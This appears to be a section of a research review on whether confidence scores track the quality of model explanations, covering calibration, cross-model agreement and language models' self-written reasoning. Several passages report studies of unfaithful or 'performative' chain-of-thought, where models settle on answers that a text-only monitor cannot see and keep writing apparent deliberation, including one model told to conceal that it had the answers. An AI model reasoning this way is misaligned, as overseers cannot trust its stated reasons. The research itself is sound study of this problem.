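A common correction for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by the same number $T$. With two classes, a confidence of $s$ becomes

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/T}}$$

If $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. All the values fall, but their order stays the same. The top tenth therefore contains the same predictions before and after the correction, and the average scores of their explanations don't change.

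To examine a fixed threshold, Carter and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their three CIFAR-10 networks and counted how many of the 10,000 test images still had a confidence of at least 0.99.

| Network | Calibration error | Images at 0.99 or above | Pixels needed for 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 3.9% → 0.9% | 7,829 → 5,805 | 2.4% → 2.9% |
| ResNet18 | 2.5% → 1.0% | 8,596 → 5,934 | 2.5% → 3.5% |
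| VGG16 | 5.0% → 1.6% | 9,048 → 23 | 2.2% → 8.3% |

For VGG16, a filter at 0.99 would have kept 90% of the images before the correction and 0.2% after it, although the network was the same. The correction also did little about the meaningless pixels. Reaching 0.99 now required a larger gap between the logits, so the subsets grew, but they remained far too small for people to recognise. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that, for text, temperature scaling cannot correct overconfidence on particular inputs, such as the question "did", because it adjusts confidence over a whole dataset.

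With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how predictions rank by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, so A is the more confident prediction. At a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates the differences between classes, A's confidence rises to 0.59 and B's to 0.77. B's rises more because its top class has a larger lead over the second.

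Such changes usually make little practical difference. Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling clearly improved the calibration of three image classifiers but hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports the same difference between calibration and ranking for language models that moderate content. Keeping the most confident half of their decisions gave an error rate 0.074 to 0.135 lower than keeping a random half, and this gain depended on how well confidence ranked the decisions rather than on calibration error. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for confidence that a language model states as a number.

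Miscalibration does more harm when it affects some inputs more than others. Suppose a classifier labels 100 long reviews with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 95 right, and labels 100 short reviews with a confidence of 0.98 and gets 70 right. Selecting the more confident half keeps only the short reviews, on which the classifier is less accurate. Rabanser and Papernot call the resulting loss the ranking error, which is the accuracy of the best possible selection minus the accuracy of the actual one, here 0.95 - 0.70 = 0.25. A correction that preserves the order of the confidences can't remove this error. Without reversing the order, a correction based on confidence alone can at best give both groups the same confidence.

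Correcting the ranking requires more information than the confidence score. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. The ranking became worse when the test images differed from the training images, for example through added distortions. An evaluator who tests explanations on a model's most confident predictions may therefore select a rather different kind of case in a new hospital than in the original one.

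These studies judge a ranking by whether the answers are right, not whether the explanations are good. Even if a model's confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, its top predictions could still include many like those in the reading test, where BERT was right without needing the question.

### Agreement between models as a filter

A filter can also use the explanations themselves. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, proposes keeping predictions for which separately trained models give similar explanations. Suppose $k$ models make the same prediction for input $x$, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the list of SHAP values from model $i$. The Explanation Reliability Score is the average rank correlation $\rho$ over all pairs of models:

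$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho\bigl(\phi_i(x), \phi_j(x)\bigr)$$

Scores above 0.7 count as reliable, scores between 0.5 and 0.7 as tentative, and scores below 0.5 as too low to treat any single explanation as definitive.

Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. All five models gave the same prediction for 68.3% of the test cases on average. Even among these cases, 35.4% of the pairwise comparisons between the models' explanations had a rank correlation below 0.5. To test the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four of the models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs. The fifth explanation agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5.

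Thackshanaramana chose the thresholds on the same datasets that produced the two figures, so the score may work less well on other data. The score also requires several trained models and applies only when their predictions agree. Mikriukov and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty, which also covers cases where predictions differ, because it reflects disagreement about the prediction itself.

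The reliability score also depends on which models are compared. The average correlation was 0.676 across the six pairs of tree-based models and 0.415 across the four pairs that included the logistic regression, for an overall average of 0.572. Leaving out the logistic regression would raise the average to 0.676, even though the remaining models' explanations would be unchanged.

A worked example in the paper shows how much the correlation between explanations depends on the exact calculation. All five models rated a defendant as likely to reoffend, but the main factor was prior convictions for one tree-based model and age for the logistic regression. The paper gives the correlation between these two explanations as 0.30, but ranking the features by the weights it lists gives a correlation of at least 0.6. A rank correlation over all the features gives only limited weight to a difference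 in the main factor.

More fundamentally, agreement between models does not measure faithfulness. The tree-based model may have relied on prior convictions and the logistic regression on age. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the low score would reflect a difference between the models. A defendant who wants to know why the court's model gave its rating needs the explanation for that model, regardless of what the other four relied on.

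Models can also agree because they share a flaw. Feng and colleagues gave 150 of their reduced sentence pairs to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Carter and colleagues found much less agreement on image fragments. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but three other networks reached only 26% to 29% on them. Comparing models could therefore show that the meaningless pixels were specific to one network, but it could easily miss the strange reasons the text models shared.

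Thackshanaramana suggests that explanations disagree mostly near the boundary between two answers. If so, the reliability score and a confidence filter would keep many of the same predictions. The paper doesn't report how the score varies with the models' confidence, so it's unclear how much the extra models add. The most informative cases would be confident predictions with a low score, because a confidence filter would not flag them.

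## Confidence and the explanations language models write themselves

A language model can explain an answer in its own words, without a separate explanation method. Researchers can measure its confidence by its output probability, its stated confidence level, or the agreement between repeated runs. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the likely answer from the model's internal activations. Each of these measures can apply to either the answer or the explanation.

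Suppose a model predicts that a patient has no heart disease. It gives this answer a probability of 0.95, repeats it in nine runs out of ten, and describes its confidence as medium. These three measures apply only to the answer. If half the runs name chest pain as the main reason and the other half name blood pressure, the model's explanation is much less certain than its answer.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses "faithful" in a second sense, to describe a response whose wording is as decisive as the model is confident. Such a response doesn't have to give any reasons, so this is a different property from the faithfulness of an explanation.

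### Confidence in the explanation itself

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) made one of the first attempts to measure confidence in the explanation, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*. They gave three OpenAI models arithmetic and common-sense questions. The models explained their answers either by ranking the important words in the question or by writing a chain of thought, a step-by-step argument leading to the answer.

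When asked for their confidence, the models almost always gave 100%, and the average was 94.46%, so the ratings were of little use for telling good explanations from bad ones. The chain-of-thought prompt also mixed confidence in the steps with confidence in the final answer.

Tanneru and colleagues had more success with what they call probing, which here means measuring agreement and involves no access to the model's activations. They paraphrased each question ten times, or ran the same question five times with some randomness, and compared the new explanations with the original. If two chains of thought have $N_a$ and $N_b$ steps, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ of these have an equivalent in the other chain, then

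$$\text{agreement} = \frac{m_a + m_b}{N_a + N_b}$$

For chains of three and five steps, with two matching steps in each, the agreement is 4/8 = 0.5.

To measure the faithfulness of the ranked words, the researchers replaced important words in the question with synonyms and checked whether the new explanation contained the synonyms. For chains of thought, they cut the text short after each step and asked for an immediate answer. If the model gave the same answer as it had with the full chain, the missing steps had probably made no difference, which counted as evidence that the chain was unfaithful. Higher agreement was associated with greater faithfulness for ranked words, and for chains of thought on four of the five datasets.

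This comparison used average scores for whole datasets of 100 questions each, so it has about five data points. It doesn't show that more stable explanations are more faithful within a single dataset. For ranked words, the two measures are also nearly the same test, because both reword the question slightly and check whether the explanation keeps its top words.

### Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanation

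Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They gave 18 language models questions with two possible answers, such as whether an employee is likely to leave a company soon. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Another language model, the predictor, then guessed the first model's answer to a similar question, usually one that differed in one or two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

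$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet 4.5 gave her low salary for her age and education. The five predictors then used each explanation to guess whether the model that wrote it would also predict that a similar employee, with more time at the company and a higher degree, would leave. All five guessed "no" from GPT-5.2's explanation and "yes" from Sonnet 4.5's, and they were right about both models.

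Explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalised gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The prompt labelled this field only "confidence", which probably meant confidence in the answer, but a model could have included the explanation in its rating. The table pools all the models, and its normalised gains are calculated from the other columns.

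| Stated confidence | Predictions | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Normalised gain | Model's answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 161,265 | 0.674 | 0.794 | 0.119 | 37% | 57.3% |
| Medium | 229,999 | 0.686 | 0.788 | 0.102 | 32% | 58.1% |
| Low | 7,862 | 0.594 | 0.639 | 0.045 | 11% | 67.8% |

When the model stated higher confidence, its explanations were more faithful, as measured by simulatability gain, but its answers were no more likely to be right. Answers with low stated confidence were correct most often. Keeping only the high-confidence cases would therefore have selected slightly better explanations and slightly worse answers.

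The models rarely stated low confidence, so most of the evidence comes from the difference between high and medium, which is only 1.7 percentage points. Pooling can also mislead if some models state high confidence more often than others. The separate results show a stronger link for some models and none for others:

| Model | Gain at high confidence | Gain at medium confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
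| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.168 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.133 | 0.047 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.115 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.176 | 0.128 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.074 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.135 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.092 | 0.117 |

The gain was larger at high confidence for all eight proprietary models, which were at or near the frontier when Mayne and colleagues ran the experiments in January 2026. The same was true of only five of the ten smaller open models. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gemma 3 4B showed a clear link between confidence and gain and Qwen3-32B showed none.

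Even where the link exists, it may not come from models having access to their own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written for the same answer by a model from another family. The normalised gain was still 88% to 95% as large, depending on the family, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply. Stated confidence may be high when one factor clearly dominates, and such cases are easy for anyone to explain. Comparing original and replacement explanations at each confidence level would test this.

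Some of the drop at low confidence may also reflect inconsistent answers rather than worse explanations. If a model answers the similar question differently from run to run, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. They did not calculate these limits separately for each confidence level, so it is unclear how much of the drop inconsistency explains.

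### Confidence in cited table cells

Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *VITAB-A*, found no consistent link between confidence and the accuracy of citations. They gave language models that can also read images a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked which cells supported the answer. They presented the tables as images and in two text formats, Markdown and JSON. These are the averages for four models with about 4 billion parameters each, over three styles of prompt:

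| Table format | Citation accuracy | Confidence from token probabilities | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 33.9% | 71.2% | 81.3% |
| Markdown | 25.6% | 73.9% | 65.3% |
| JSON | 0.9% | 56.5% | 49.4% |

The researchers supplied the answer, and both kinds of confidence concern only the cited cells. Token-probability confidence compares the probability of the chosen cell with those of the other cells. For stated confidence, the researchers showed the model the selection in a separate prompt and asked how certain it was that the selection was completely correct.

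With JSON tables, the models were about 50% confident in citations that were almost always wrong. This is severe overconfidence, but it doesn't settle whether the more confident citations were the better ones. Alqurnawi and colleagues measured the match between confidence $c_i$ and accuracy $a_i$ with an alignment score:

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

They also describe the results as correlations, but the score can be high even when confidence does not distinguish accurate citations from inaccurate ones. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.3 and is always wrong gets 0.91. The highest score in the study, 0.88, came from Molmo2 on JSON tables, where its citations were 1% accurate and its average confidence was 28%. Testing whether confidence can pick out accurate citations would require comparing a single model's confident and unconfident citations on the same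 format.

Citation accuracy also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the correct cells are the ones that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. In this experiment, the model didn't have to work out the answer, so there was no earlier reasoning for the citation to reflect. A perturbation test of faithfulness would first have to let the model answer the question itself.

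### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and their confidence can change as they write. If a model is already confident in its answer at the start, it may still write what looks like deliberation even though the answer is settled. Confident answers would then come with less faithful reasoning, the opposite of what one would expect from the case for a confidence filter.

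Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B settle on an answer before their chain of thought shows it. They tried to predict each final answer from only the beginning of the chain of thought, using a probe, a forced immediate answer, and a monitor, which was another language model that could see only the text. If the probe can identify the answer long before the monitor can, the model has already settled on an answer that the text doesn't reveal. They call this performative reasoning.

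On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, the models often wrote as if they were still working out an answer that the probe could already predict. They did this much less often on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The measure was the difference in how the accuracy of the probe and the monitor changed over the course of the text, where zero means that the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. In one MMLU response, the probe was over 90% confident from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

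The text still contained some information about confidence. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. In these responses, 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps contained reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in the others. A reader could take frequent steps of this kind as a sign of real uncertainty, though their timing did not reliably match the shifts in the probe's confidence.

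Other studies find that models often have their answer early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after each sentence of its reasoning. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a simple probe can read a model's final answer from its activations before the model has written any reasoning. Shifting the activations in the probe's direction changed the answer far more than equally large shifts in unrelated directions, so the early signal helps cause the answer.

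The pattern depends on the model as well as the question. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that the probability of the final answer stayed mostly flat while ordinary instruction-tuned models reasoned, but rose clearly in models that had learned to reason from the outputs of stronger models.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied questions on which reasoning made a large difference. They excluded cases where the model was right without reasoning, and cases where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. If $p_i$ is the confidence after step $i$, the commitment boundary is the step with the largest rise:

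$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Confidence usually jumped at this step instead of growing gradually. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the text for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. The models often kept hedging and rechecking after it, but this had little effect on the answer.

Scalena and colleagues tested which text mattered by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for changes after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The setup made the answer somewhat more likely to stay the same after later changes, because the model could still see the intact early reasoning, whereas the researchers removed the later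 text when they changed the early part. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text still had some effect.

### Is the reasoning less faithful?

Text after the commitment boundary is unfaithful if it presents a settled question as open. But an explanation written after the model reaches its answer can still give the right reasons, just as a doctor may recognise measles at a glance and then correctly list the signs that led to the diagnosis. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly when their initial beliefs were strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely when those beliefs were weak.

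A model's written reasons also sometimes hardly reflect its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that leading models sometimes write arguments to support biased answers, and that their activations partly encode the bias before the reasoning begins. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines models given information that conflicts with what they know. The models' arguments for different decisions were about 96% as similar as their arguments for the same decision. Stated confidence correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model knew the fact, so it contained a little information that the argument did not.

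Confidence at the end of the reasoning gives yet another result. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared the steps a conclusion logically needs with the steps that actually influence the model's probabilities. If $D_2$ is the influence of the necessary steps and $D_1$ is the additional influence of all the others, then

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

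The measure is sensitive to hidden influences. When Liu and colleagues gave a model the answers to mathematics problems and told it not to mention that it had them, the unfaithfulness of its final answers rose from 3.1% to 5.0%.

Final answers were less faithful when the model was less certain. The rank correlation between unfaithfulness and the entropy of the answer ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. Saturation may explain some of this, because it keeps $D_1$ close to zero when the necessary steps already make the answer almost certain. The unfaithfulness of the chain of thought as a whole had no clear link with the entropy of the answer. Neither measure of unfaithfulness had a consistent link with correctness.

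### How the findings fit together

These results look contradictory only if confidence and explanation quality mean the same thing in every study:

| Study | Confidence in | Measure of confidence | Test of the explanation | Explanations at higher confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanneru and colleagues | Explanation | Agreement between runs | Synonym swaps, early answers | More faithful on most datasets |
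| Mayne and colleagues | Probably the answer | Stated level | Prediction of similar answers | More informative for proprietary models |
| Alqurnawi and colleagues | Cited cells | Token probabilities and stated level | Match with human annotations | No consistent link |
| Boppana and colleagues | Answer, during reasoning | Probe and forced answers | Whether the text reveals the answer in time | Less faithful, mainly on easy questions |
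| Liu and colleagues | Answer, after reasoning | Entropy of token probabilities | Influence of unnecessary steps | More faithful for the final answer only |

A single explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose that, because an employee joined recently, a model assigns a 95% probability from the start that she will leave. It writes several paragraphs weighing her salary and commute before giving her short time at the company as the main reason. Cutting the text after the first sentence doesn't change the answer, so the deliberation was performative. But if the model predicts that a similar employee with ten years at the company will stay, the explanation has helped an observer predict its behaviour. The explanation would still fail a comparison with human annotations if the annotators marked salary as the better evidence.

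The timing of the confidence measurement also matters. Before the model writes its reasoning, one answer might have a probability of 0.95 and another 0.30, with both reaching 0.99 afterward. A filter on final confidence would keep both, although the reasoning made a large difference only to the second.
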